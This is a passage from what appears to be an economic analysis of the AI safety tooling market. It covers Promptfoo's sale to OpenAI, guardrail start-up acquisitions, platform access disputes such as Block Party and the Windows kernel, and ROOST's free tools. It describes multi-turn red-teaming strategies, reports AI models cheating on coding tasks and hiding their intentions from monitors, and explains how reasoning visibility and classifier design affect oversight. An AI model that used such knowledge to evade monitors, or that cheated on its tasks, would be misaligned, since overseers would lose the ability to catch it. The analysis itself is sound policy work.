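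Tool makers that stay also depend on terms set by Anthropic, which now competes with them. In October 2026 Anthropic reduced what outside hooks can approve in auto mode in the cloud version of Cowork, its agent for office work. For example, a hook there can no longer approve a shell command, so the request waits for an answer or fails. This is a sensible precaution, since a badly written or hostile hook could approve a dangerous command. In the same month Anthropic made hooks more useful for blocking by letting firms stop any action whose hook fails to run. Together, the changes helped monitors that only block actions, but Anthropic's classifier took over part of the work of tools that approve safe actions to spare users interruptions.

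## Promptfoo and other guardrail start-ups bought by larger firms

A model developer can buy a safety tool instead of building one. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a start-up whose software tests AI applications for weaknesses before release. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents as "coworkers" (OpenAI, 2026).

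Ian Webster began Promptfoo while he worked at the chat service Discord, and founded the company with Michael D'Angelo in 2024. It raised $23.6 million, including $18.4 million in July 2025, according to Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo*. PitchBook, which tracks private investments, valued it at about $86 million after that round. OpenAI and Promptfoo did not disclose the terms of the sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026).

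### What Promptfoo sold

To use Promptfoo, a developer writes a file that lists prompts, AI models and test cases. Promptfoo sends every case to every model and checks the answers. Deschryver explains in *Testing AI prompts and comparing models with promptfoo* that some checks follow fixed rules, such as a limit on cost, while others use an AI model to grade the answer. The same file can compare models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same test cases.

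Promptfoo generates its own test cases for red-teaming. Each plugin covers one kind of failure, and a strategy determines how the attack reaches the application. To test a pharmacy's chatbot, for example, one plugin would try to draw out recommendations for unapproved uses of medicines. The Hydra strategy would then adapt the attack over several turns based on the chatbot's replies. The paid version also suggests fixes and ranks them by severity.

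Promptfoo's basic tool is free and open source. Sacra, an investment research firm, describes the paid version as a subscription for shared dashboards, access controls, compliance reports and support. The free version includes 10,000 probes (single requests sent to the application during red-teaming) a month, and customers can buy more. Webster and D'Angelo reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and 130,000 were active each month. Most of these developers probably paid nothing.

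### What happened after the sale

OpenAI said it would continue to build the open-source project. In a post on X, it also promised to keep the current licence and support existing customers, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. OpenAI's announcement did not mention testing rival developers' models, but Webster and D'Angelo wrote that Promptfoo would keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models".

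Promptfoo's MIT licence protects users more firmly than the promises do, because it lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. OpenAI could put later versions under stricter terms, but people who already have a copy could keep using and improving it.

The promises held for at least the first eight months. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison of 16 products, found in November that Promptfoo was still MIT-licensed, had released a new version on 25 October and still offered 10,000 free probes a month. In April, Promptfoo was still advertising side-by-side comparisons of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and it named both companies as users. It is harder to tell whether the team adds tests for new Claude models as quickly as for new GPT models.

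OpenAI then gave up its own testing product, Evals, and in June 2026 recommended that its customers move to Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing tests would become read-only on 31 October, and Evals was scheduled to shut down on 30 November. Evals could also test other companies' models, so the change did not widen the range of models that customers could compare. But Promptfoo keeps tests in a file that the customer controls, which makes them easier to take elsewhere. OpenAI closed its own product in favour of the one it had bought, whereas competition authorities often worry that a buyer will close the acquired product to protect its own.

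### What a model developer gains from owning a tester

Before the sale, Promptfoo told customers that security had become the largest obstacle to releasing AI applications. If so, a testing tool also earns money for the company whose model the application runs on. Suppose a bank will spend $1 million a year on a model for its chatbot. If better testing lets the bank launch three months sooner, the model developer sells an extra $250,000 of usage. If the developer keeps 40 cents of each dollar after costs, as in the auto mode example, it gains $100,000. An independent tester could not charge the developer for this gain, but a developer that owns the tester receives it directly.

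OpenAI receives this gain only if the bank chooses an OpenAI model, so it has a reason to favour its own platform. Suppose ten customers use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and each pays OpenAI $50,000 a year for the tester. If the tester stopped covering Claude, OpenAI would lose $50,000 a year for each customer that switched to another tester and gain, say, $300,000 a year after costs for each customer that moved its Claude work to OpenAI. If two moved and eight left, OpenAI would gain $600,000 and lose $400,000 a year.

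OpenAI would gain so much from a customer that switches because firms spend far more on models than on testing them. However, few firms would change models to keep a testing tool, especially one they could copy for free, and some might be annoyed enough to take their other business away from OpenAI. Slower or weaker support for Claude would draw fewer complaints than ending it, and customers who cannot easily judge a tester's quality might not notice.

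Suspicion of bias alone could drive customers away. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* predicts that firms using several models may prefer testers that no model developer owns, and suggests Protect AI, SPLX and Noma Security. When it came out, larger security firms had already bought two of the three. Security firms have less reason than model developers to favour one model over another, but customers looking for an independent supplier had fewer choices than the list implied.

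### Most buyers have been security firms

The table shows some of the sales from 2024 to 2026.

| Kind of buyer | Start-up | Main product | Buyer | Announced | Price, if announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Promptfoo | Testing and red-teaming | OpenAI | March 2026 | – |
| Security or networking firm | Robust Intelligence | Model testing and a guardrail | Cisco | August 2024 | – |
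| | Protect AI | Model scanning and run-time protection | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | – |
| | CalypsoAI | Guardrails and red-teaming | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million |
| | Lakera | Guardrail against prompt injection | Check Point | September 2025 | – |
| | SPLX | Red-teaming | Zscaler | November 2025 | – |
| | Dreadnode | Red-teaming | CrowdStrike | 2026, not closed by 9 November | – |
| Other software firm | Enkrypt AI | Red-teaming and guardrails | Anaconda | August 2026 | – |

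The Agent Security Index comparison includes six commercial red-teaming products. By November 2026, the makers of three of them (SPLX, Enkrypt AI and Dreadnode) had sold their companies or agreed to.

A security firm that buys a guardrail start-up gains by adding the tool to products it already sells to thousands of companies, not by getting customers to use more tokens. This could help outsiders more than independent sales of the tool would, because a company that never looked for a guardrail may get one with its next security contract. Security firms also have a reason to cover every major model, since their customers use several.

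### How a likely sale can pay for a new tool

Investors in a start-up can get their money back from profits or by selling the company. The economist Eric Rasmusen analysed buyouts in *Entry for Buyout* (1988). In his model, a newcomer that would lose money by competing may still enter a market, because an established firm would rather buy it than compete with it. Once the newcomer has paid for its factory, it will stay and take sales until someone buys it out.

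A tool maker usually sells a complement to the developer's product, so the developer has less reason to want the maker gone. The maker can still struggle to recover the cost of building the tool. In the first worked example, the cheaper monitor cost $60,000 to build, and its $60,000 in sales leave $40,000 after running costs, so the maker is $20,000 short.

The developer has no reason to offer more than $40,000 for the monitor. The $70,000 it might seem willing to pay includes $30,000 from extra usage, which it would receive without buying anything because the maker will keep the monitor running anyway. The maker therefore cannot recover the cost of building the monitor.

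Competition between buyers can raise the price. Suppose two model developers each gain $30,000 when the monitor covers their agents, and each fears that the other would buy the monitor and stop covering competitors. Losing the sale could cost a developer its $30,000, so it would bid up to $70,000 if it could keep all the monitor's customers. The maker could then recover its $60,000. The possibility that a buyer will drop rivals is bad for customers, but in this example it also makes the monitor worth building.

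A security firm can pay more for the monitor without such a threat if it can sell it to many more customers than the maker could reach. If the firm could sell twice as many copies at the same prices, with the same running cost, the monitor would be worth $100,000 to it. It might then pay enough to cover the cost of building the monitor, but the maker would still need another bidder or some bargaining skill to get that price.

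Of the buyers in the table, only F5 announced a price. Journalists have reported figures for some of the other deals, often from unnamed sources. Founders and investors who don't know what earlier companies sold for will find it harder to judge whether a buyout would repay them.

### When a likely sale discourages new companies

Investors use the term "kill zone" for markets so close to a dominant company's business that they will not fund start-ups there. One explanation is that the dominant company will copy the product. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) offers another, in which even the prospect of a generous buyout can discourage entry.

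The argument starts with the early users of a new service, who care about its technical quality and will put up with the trouble of switching to it. Ordinary users follow once enough others have joined. But if the early users expect a company such as Facebook to buy the service and add the features to its own, they can avoid the trouble of switching by waiting. The start-up then has fewer users when it sells, so it gets a lower price, and investors who foresee this do not fund it.

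The researchers found that venture capital for similar start-ups fell after major acquisitions by Facebook and Google. Funding might have fallen anyway, since large acquisitions often happen when interest in a kind of product is at its peak. Prado and Bauer (2022) studied a much larger set of acquisitions by big technology companies and found that venture funding in the same line of business rose temporarily afterwards.

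The theory fits testing tools poorly. A developer can install Promptfoo with one command and gains little from other people using it, so they have little reason to wait. Several security firms are also competing to buy such companies. The theory better fits a monitor for a single agent, because a firm that expects the agent's developer to offer a free monitor soon may put off buying and integrating one. Auto mode has given firms good reason to expect that.

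### Whether profit pays for the right safety work

Supporters of for-profit safety companies argue, much as Luthien and Apollo did when they changed their legal form, that customers and investors can provide more money than donors, and faster. When a larger firm buys a start-up, the investors also get money to put into the next one. Promptfoo fits this account well. It grew from a side project into a tool with 130,000 monthly users in about two years, and its free version reached many people who would never have paid for it.

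Critics reply that profit directs the work towards harms that customers suffer. Much of what these companies sold supports that criticism. The guardrails in the table mainly protect the customers who buy them, and Promptfoo's *Release Notes* list tests for banks and telecoms companies, as well as reports that match international standards for managing AI.

The same notes also include tests that protect other people. One, named after the American law COPPA, checks whether an application collects personal information from children without a parent's consent, which the law forbids. Another looks for the kind of medical advice in the pharmacy example, which could endanger patients. Children and patients do not buy Promptfoo, but companies that harm them can face fines or lawsuits, so companies also have a financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders when the law holds them liable for it.

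Industry checklists can have a similar effect. In December 2025 Promptfoo matched its tests to a list of threats to AI agents published by OWASP, a security non-profit. The list includes deceptive behaviour by agents, a risk that few companies would otherwise ask a supplier to test for. But a company that buys tests to complete a checklist mainly needs to show that it ran them, so the supplier has little reason to make the deception test difficult.

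Even a good test prevents harm only if the deployer acts on the result. As with buying a monitor, a deployer that considers only its own losses will leave some weaknesses unfixed, even though fixing them would be worth the cost if everyone's losses were counted.

The sale to OpenAI does not remove this limit. OpenAI lists prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks, misuse of tools and "out-of-policy agent behaviors" among the risks that Frontier will test for. The company running the agent presumably sets the policy. If a debt collector's policy allowed its agent to call people at midnight, the agent could make those calls and still pass the test.

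## Block Party on Twitter and antivirus on Windows: who controls access

Promptfoo can test any model that answers its requests, so it needs little cooperation from model developers. Filters and monitors need more, because they have to see and act on what happens on a platform, and the platform's owner decides whether they can. Two cases that predate AI agents had opposite outcomes. Block Party, which protected people from harassment on Twitter, stopped its service there in 2023 after Twitter raised the price of access. Antivirus makers have kept deep access to Windows for two decades, partly because competition authorities were watching Microsoft.

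### Block Party loses its access

Tracy Chou, a software engineer who had been harassed online, launched Block Party in January 2021. It worked much like a spam filter. Users chose rules, such as hiding anyone with a new account or few followers, and Block Party muted the accounts that matched. It moved their messages to a folder that the user or a trusted friend could check later. It could also block everyone who had liked or retweeted an abusive post.

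Block Party worked through Twitter's API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software read and act on the platform. TIME reports that Twitter gave Block Party free access under a contract and in return got an anti-harassment tool that took up little of Twitter's engineers' time. According to Tubefilter (2022), Twitter had contacted the start-up to make sure it could build on the API. Block Party raised $4.8 million in September 2022, and Twitter's director of machine learning ethics was among the investors.

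Elon Musk bought Twitter the following month. Engadget's *Twitter says startups can 'experiment' with its data for $5,000 a month* (2023) lists the changes that followed.

| 2023 | What Twitter did |
|---|---|
| January | Cut off most third-party apps for using Twitter |
| February | Announced the end of free API access, then delayed it |
| March | Introduced new tiers, including Basic at $100 a month and Enterprise at a custom price |
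| April | Shut off the old free access |
| 25 May | Added a Pro tier at $5,000 a month |

Enterprise access started at $42,000 a month, compared with $2,899 for the most expensive tier under the old prices, according to Social Media Today. The new price came to $504,000 a year, more than a tenth of what Block Party had raised the previous September. Chou could not afford to stay, though accounts differ on whether that price would have bought enough data. TIME reports that Twitter wanted this amount for enough data to keep the app running, while Chou said in an interview for Reimagining the Internet's *Twitter Blocked Tracy Chou's Anti-Harassment App* that even the $42,000 tier would not have covered Block Party's needs.

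The contract had protected Block Party for longer than most developers were protected, but it expired on 31 May. Block Party (2023) told users on 30 May that its filters would stop the next day and that most other safety tools for Twitter had already shut down. Chou said she had become less willing to post without the tool. She also worried about people who would have wanted to hear from users who went quiet. Those readers had benefited from Block Party without using it.

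Musk said he ended free access because scammers were using it to run bots, and that a fee of about $100 a month with an identity check would stop them. That would justify the Basic tier but hardly a $42,000 price. TIME suggests that Twitter needed the money, having reportedly lost more than two-thirds of its revenue since the takeover, and wanted to charge AI companies for training data. Chou gave a similar explanation. Block Party needed a lot of data to protect people, so a price aimed at AI companies affected it too.

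Its next product, Privacy Party, was a browser extension that helps people change the privacy settings on their social media accounts. Block Party's *Introducing Privacy Party* (2023) explains that the company had asked how to reduce attacks without relying on an API, adding "Fool me once, etc." The extension can make someone harder to find or impersonate, but it does not sort through incoming abuse as the old product did. In March 2026, Block Party (2026) announced that DeleteMe, which removes people's personal data from the web, had bought the company.

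### How an expected price rise stops a tool from being built

In the first worked example, the hold-up was a model developer withdrawing its contribution. A new access fee can do the same damage. Suppose a tool costs $300,000 to build, then brings in $200,000 a year and costs $50,000 a year to run for three years. If access to the platform is free, the maker earns $450,000 after running costs and ends up $150,000 ahead.

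Suppose the platform introduces an access fee of $120,000 a year after the first year. The maker would still earn $30,000 a year by staying, so it pays the fee. Over three years it earns $150,000 + $30,000 + $30,000 = $210,000, which is $90,000 less than the tool cost to build. The platform collects $240,000.

A maker who is unsure whether the fee is coming may choose to build a simpler version. Suppose this version costs $100,000 to build and leaves $70,000 a year after running costs. If the fee came, that income would not cover it, so the maker would close the tool after a year and lose $30,000 overall. The table shows the maker's expected profit from each version.

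| Chance of the fee | Full tool | Simpler tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $150,000 | $110,000 |
| 25% | $90,000 | $75,000 |
| 50% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| 75% | −$30,000 | $5,000 |
| 90% | −$66,000 | −$16,000 |

The maker switches to the simpler tool once the chance of a fee passes 40 percent, although the full tool would still make money on average up to 62.5 percent. Above about 79 percent, the maker builds nothing. In both cases, both users and outsiders lose protection because of a fee that the platform may never charge.

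Block Party's experience fits this account only in part. A platform that wants to profit from hold-up should leave the maker just enough to keep operating, but Twitter's price was so high that Block Party left and Twitter collected nothing from it. The price looks more like one set for large buyers of data, with no exception for small safety tools. Twitter could make exceptions, and it restored free access for emergency services in May 2023. Still, the platform's motive matters little to a maker deciding whether to build. In the example, a fee of $504,000 a year would force the full tool to close after one year and leave its maker with a loss of $150,000.

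### Antivirus makers and the Windows kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the computer's memory, files and hardware. Software that runs in the kernel can see almost everything the computer does, so the kernel is a good place to catch a virus. It is also a good place for a virus to hide. For years, antivirus makers had altered the Windows kernel so their products could intercept suspicious activity.

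In 2006 Microsoft was preparing Windows Vista, whose 64-bit versions included PatchGuard, a feature that stopped other software from altering the kernel. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) reported that in October the antivirus maker McAfee took out a full-page advertisement in the Financial Times accusing Microsoft of shutting out security firms. McAfee also objected to the lack of access to Windows Security Center, the screen that showed users whether their computer was protected.

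Its rival Symantec was more careful. A spokesman said the company did not want Microsoft to remove PatchGuard and was only answering enquiries from the European Union, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006). eWeek's *Microsoft Caves on Vista Security* reported that Symantec wanted certified security firms to have a defined way through PatchGuard.

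Microsoft argued that closing the kernel made Windows safer. Ben Fathi, a Microsoft executive, told eWeek that the antivirus makers wanted "to keep the patients sick so they can keep serving up the medicine". Microsoft said that its security product, OneCare, had no more kernel access than competing products. But analysts cited by IT World Canada pointed out that Microsoft did not sell the kinds of protection that PatchGuard interfered with. The rule therefore put its competitors at a considerable disadvantage without affecting Microsoft. InformationWeek's *McAfee, Symantec Hit Back Against Changes To Windows* adds that a new start-up screen invited Vista users to sign up for OneCare.

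The security firms had not filed formal antitrust complaints at that point, but they had raised their concerns with the US Justice Department and the European Commission. The Commission had fined Microsoft more than $600 million in 2004, so Microsoft had reason to take the Commission's questions seriously. In mid-October 2006 it promised the Commission that it would change Vista to help rival firms. McAfee and Symantec complained within days that Microsoft was falling short of that promise, according to CDRinfo's *Firms say Microsoft fails to keep EU bargain* (2006).

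Microsoft kept PatchGuard and committed to publishing interfaces for security software. Antivirus makers could no longer alter the kernel, but they could still run their own drivers inside it. In 2009 Microsoft went further and promised the Commission that other security firms would have access to the same Windows interfaces as its own security products.

### The cost of deep access

On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Windows software. Because part of that software ran in the kernel, the fault crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed appointments. The losses to stranded passengers, most of whom had never heard of CrowdStrike, were a harmful spillover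 from a safety tool.

The 2009 undertaking requires Microsoft to treat other companies' security products the same as its own. A Microsoft spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that it prevented the company from closing Windows as Apple had closed its Mac operating system. But Microsoft could have closed Windows and still met the undertaking by moving its own security products out of the kernel as well. That would have been a bigger sacrifice for Microsoft than shutting out only the others, which is presumably what the Commission intended.

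Microsoft has since been preparing a way for all security software to run outside the Windows kernel. It met security firms in September 2024 and in November announced a programme to make Windows more resilient. In June 2025 it said that selected firms would receive a private preview the following month of a platform that lets antivirus software run in user mode, as ordinary applications do, where a crash does not bring down the computer. It also began requiring partner firms to release updates gradually and watch for problems. In the June announcement, Microsoft gave no date for excluding kernel drivers.

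Security firms that make this move will depend for what they can see on new interfaces controlled by Microsoft, which sells a competing product, Defender. They have protections that Block Party lacked, including Microsoft's written commitment to a regulator and large corporate customers who would complain to Microsoft if their antivirus stopped working.

### What AI platforms show to outside monitors

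A monitor for AI agents depends on what the platform exposes, as Watcher's reliance on hooks showed. The range is fairly wide.

| Information | What an outside monitor can usually see |
|---|---|
| Commands, file changes and their results | Yes, through hooks or logs, if the agent provides them |
| The user's instructions | Yes, in most set-ups |
| Messages between agents | Sometimes; Codex encrypts most of them |
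| The model's reasoning | A summary, or text that only the developer can decrypt |
| The model's internal states | No, unless the model's weights are public |

Reasoning is the text a model generates while working towards an answer. OpenAI hid the full text when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and now offers summaries. Anthropic showed the full text for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but began summarizing longer reasoning with the Claude 4 models in May 2025. Customers who needed the full text had to ask Anthropic's sales team.

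Developers have a commercial reason to hide their models' reasoning. A competitor can train its own model on another model's outputs, a technique called distillation, and detailed reasoning is especially useful for this. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one of its reasons in 2024. It also argued that hiding the reasoning lets the company leave it unpolished, which makes it more useful for the company's own monitoring.

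An outside monitor could lose a lot if it cannot read a model's reasoning. An agent that deletes a folder runs the same command whether it is tidying up or destroying evidence, and only its reasoning may show which. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a monitor that could read a model's full reasoning caught 95 percent of its cheating on coding tasks, while one that saw only its actions and outputs caught 60 percent. Those results came from one model and one kind of misbehaviour, and the gap would be smaller for a model that had learned to hide its intentions.

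Terms of use also limit how outsiders can build tools. OpenAI's 2025 business terms barred customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, except for models that classify or organise data and that the customer did not distribute or sell. A bank could therefore train a guardrail on GPT's outputs for its own use, but a start-up could not rely on the exception to train one for sale. Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its services to build competing products or train competing models.

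Whether a guardrail competes with a model is debatable, but the tool maker's case that it doesn't became weaker once both companies began to offer their own reviewers. A maker can avoid the problem by training on the outputs of open models whose licences allow it, or by asking for written permission, which leaves the decision to the model developer. Paying for a model to grade each action, as Watcher does, involves no training.

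### Claude subscriptions and third-party agents

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that, from noon the next day, its monthly subscriptions would no longer cover use through third-party tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. thezvi's *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* quotes the announcement by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Users could still connect third-party tools to Claude, but they had to buy extra usage or pay by the token. Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit equal to a month's fee, and refunds to those who wanted them.

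Cherny cited limited capacity, saying that demand for Claude was growing quickly and that the subscriptions had not been designed for the way these tools used it. This is plausible, because a subscriber who used the $200 plan to its limit got tokens far below the normal price, and Anthropic took a loss. One developer suggested that third-party tools also cost more to serve because they made poor use of caching, which avoids processing the same text twice.

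OpenClaw is an agent, not a safety tool, but the rule could also affect a safety tool built the same way. Suppose a volunteer writes a free monitor that sends each action to Claude for review under the user's own subscription. The reviews would have cost users nothing extra before the change, but afterwards users would have had to pay for each one, and many would probably have switched the monitor off. The change would not have affected monitors that are billed by the token or that run a small model on the user's machine, as GuardClaw does.

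Tool makers had one day's notice, but users had an alternative because OpenAI, which had hired OpenClaw's creator, still let its own subscribers use the tool. thezvi expected OpenAI to follow Anthropic eventually. A platform that competes for customers has less freedom to change its terms than Twitter had in 2023.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI that offers its customers models from several developers. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would not give Cursor its next model, Astra, and would end Cursor's access to its existing models, with a proposed cut-off on 12 November.

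OpenAI said it was canceling its contract with Cursor because it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk's takeover, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The Cursor contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice permitted, 76 days. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to tbreak.

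The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended the access without setting a new cut-off date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the editor, by then renamed Grok Build by SpaceX, and added Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections for how OpenAI's models and their outputs can be used, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026). Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

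OpenAI has not explained in detail why it changed its mind. Clubic cites speculation from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted to raise its revenue before listing on the stock exchange. Cursor had advantages that a small safety company would lack. It brought OpenAI a lot of business, and its owner had just paid $60 billion for it. Its users could also have kept using OpenAI's models by entering their own API keys and paying standard prices.

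Change-of-ownership clauses matter for safety start-ups too, since many founders hope to sell. A monitor that relies on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth less to either company if the other could cancel its contract after the sale. Investors who expect this will pay less for an early stake in the start-up.

### Contracts, published interfaces and access duties

A contract can prevent hold-up if it lasts long enough for the maker to recover its costs. In the earlier example, a guarantee of free access for two years would leave the maker of the full tool $30,000 ahead even if the platform was certain to charge the fee in the third. A notice period of 76 days would postpone only about $25,000 of fees, and the maker would still lose $65,000. Short notice mainly helps users by giving them time to switch. Anthropic's trouble with capacity shows why few platforms will want to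 promise prices years ahead, particularly if they cannot predict their own costs.

When Microsoft replaced other firms' alterations to the Windows kernel with documented interfaces, it could change Windows internals without breaking those firms' products, and the firms knew what they could rely on. But a documented interface can still become expensive, as Twitter's did, or leave out what a monitor needs.

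Competition law can require a company to provide access, usually when it dominates a market. The law does not cover every case of withdrawn access. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that the EU's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but in Cursor's case the provider was leaving.

Chou favours a right for users instead. California's privacy law already lets people appoint an "authorised agent" to exercise some of their data rights, but it does not require platforms to give the agent an API. A bill introduced in New York in 2023 would have explicitly required this. A similar right for AI agents might let a firm choose any monitor for the agents it pays for, on the same terms as the developer's own monitor.

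Platforms have reasonable objections to such duties. Chou said some people at social media companies mention Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through a third-party app. They fear being blamed for what an outside tool does. A coding agent's logs can contain passwords and unreleased code, so an insecure monitor could leak what it is meant to protect. A regulator could reduce this risk by limiting access to certified makers, as Symantec proposed in 2006, though small makers might struggle to pay for certification.

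An equal-access rule modelled on Microsoft's 2009 undertaking would also give rival monitors less access than it seems to. According to thezvi's account of auto mode's design in April 2026, Anthropic's classifier deliberately ignores the agent's reasoning and looks at its actions, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. The rule would therefore entitle a rival monitor to see the same actions, but Anthropic could still withhold the reasoning.

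## ROOST and safety software given away free

Block Party needed Twitter's permission to read the messages it filtered. A platform that wants to protect its own users can already read what they post, but a small platform may not be able to afford software to sort through the posts. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), an American charity, gives away open-source software for this. Anyone can run and change the code, and ROOST could not take back copies already in use.

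ROOST launched in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, having raised more than $27 million for its first four years. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) lists Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox among the founding partners, along with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several foundations. The companies also contribute technical expertise, according to Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group*.

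Three months earlier, Columbia University and Mozilla had brought together more than 45 AI specialists in San Francisco. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) reported that the field was full of duplicate tools that often did not work together, which made safety more expensive for developers. Camille François, the first author, became ROOST's president.

### What ROOST has released

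Osprey, one of the two main programs ROOST maintains, checks platform events such as messages and new accounts against rules written by the platform's staff. A rule might flag any account that sends the same link to 200 strangers. Discord built Osprey for itself and donated it, and Bluesky and Matrix now use it too. ROOST reported in 2026 that Osprey handled more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as Bluesky, although an earlier ROOST roadmap put the figure in the hundreds of millions.

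Coop helps people review what rules or users have flagged. It puts cases in queues, records each decision and sends reports of child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States. Coop began as Cove, a start-up's paid product. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) explains that ROOST bought the technology with donors' money in July 2025 and spent several months rebuilding it so that customers could run it on their own servers. Version 1.0 came out in June 2026.

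A charity can pay for benefits that a commercial buyer would ignore. In the Promptfoo section's example, a model developer would offer at most $40,000 for a monitor that had cost $60,000 to build. A charity that bought the monitor for $60,000, spent $20,000 running it and gave it away would produce at least $290,000 of benefit for $80,000. Founders would build the monitor if they could count on such a buyer, but ROOST believes its purchase of Cove was the first of its kind.

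The evidence on Coop's benefits comes from ROOST and its users. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* cites a company with tens of millions of users that estimated a drop of about 95 percent in its annual spending on safety tools. ROOST's November post gave the same percentage for the safety team's costs, which is less plausible because the company still has to pay its reviewers.

Kyodo, a messaging platform, has a much smaller team. According to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), Kyodo pays $260 a month to run Coop for six reviewers, 60 percent less than the alternatives. In under two weeks, Kyodo sent NCMEC 19 reports on threats that its old system would have missed. Those reports may protect children who never pay for Coop, some of whom may not use Kyodo.

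ROOST limits its work to organisations that host content. Its project roadmap excludes tools that people use themselves while browsing, so ROOST would not have built Block Party. Discord and Cove also did not design these programs to watch coding agents. The case therefore applies more directly to chatbot guardrails than to monitors such as Watcher.

### Free models and services from AI companies

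ROOST also distributes guardrail models made by others. It worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025. A deployer gives the model a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. The deployer can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI cautioned that the model could be too slow and expensive to check every message, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could be more accurate.

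The table lists some of the free options. A model has open weights if its maker publishes the numbers that training produced, so others can run it on their own computers.

| Tool | Maker | Terms | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes (2025) | OpenAI | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence | Text, against the deployer's own policy |
| Moderation API | OpenAI | Free service on OpenAI's servers | Text and images, for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm |
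| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | Meta | Open weights, Meta's own licence | Prompts and replies, including images, for 14 kinds of harm |
| Shieldstral (2026) | Mistral | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence | Text and images |
| PolicyLM-1.7B (2026) | Musubi | Open weights | Text, against the deployer's own policy |
| Voice safety classifier, version 3 (2026) | Roblox | Open source | Voice chat in 30 languages, for eight kinds of violation |
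| Child abuse image classifier (2026) | OpenAI | Free to organisations that OpenAI approves | Images, including ones nobody has reported before |

The Apache licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Meta's licence is more restrictive, because companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for permission. A hosted service gives users the least protection against hold-up, since its owner can change the terms or close it, as OpenAI did with Evals.

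A free classifier also creates review work that somebody has to pay for. Roblox's voice classifier catches 61 percent of violations at a 1 percent false-positive rate, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*. Suppose a platform checks a million voice clips, of which 1,000 break its rules. The classifier would find 610 of them and wrongly flag 9,990 others, so reviewers would listen to about 17 clips for each real violation they found.

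OpenAI requires approved users of its child abuse classifier to have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) argues that a free detector therefore helps small platforms only if they can also afford review and reporting, and notes that Coop is the only free tool that provides both. OpenAI also published the classifier's weaknesses, including poorer results on images of the youngest children. Deployers need to know these weaknesses before deciding how much human review to pay for.

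### Why firms pay for something everyone can use

The economist Mancur Olson introduced the idea of a privileged group, in which one member gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Discord was in a similar position with Osprey. Suppose a rules engine costs $1 million to build and saves its owner $1.2 million. The owner builds it even if nobody else will ever use it. Once the $1 million is spent, it no longer affects the decision to give the engine away. If tidying up the code and writing instructions costs $100,000, the owner needs only $100,000 of further gain, perhaps from outsiders who fix bugs, from recruitment or from a better reputation with regulators.

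Coop had no such owner, so several parties had to share the cost. Suppose a tool costs $1 million and each of four firms would gain $400,000 from it, so no firm will build it alone. If all four split the cost, each pays $250,000 and comes out ahead. If one drops out, the other three still come out ahead paying about $333,000 each, and the fourth gets the tool for free. But if two drop out, the other two would each have to pay $500,000, more than the tool is worth to them, so nobody builds it.

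Three firms are therefore the smallest group that can pay for the tool, and none of the three gains by leaving. If a foundation gave $300,000, two firms could pay the rest at $350,000 each. The gift would make the tool easier to fund but could let the third firm stop paying. ROOST's funders include companies and foundations, and without knowing what each company gained, nobody can tell how much of the $27 million companies would have given anyway.

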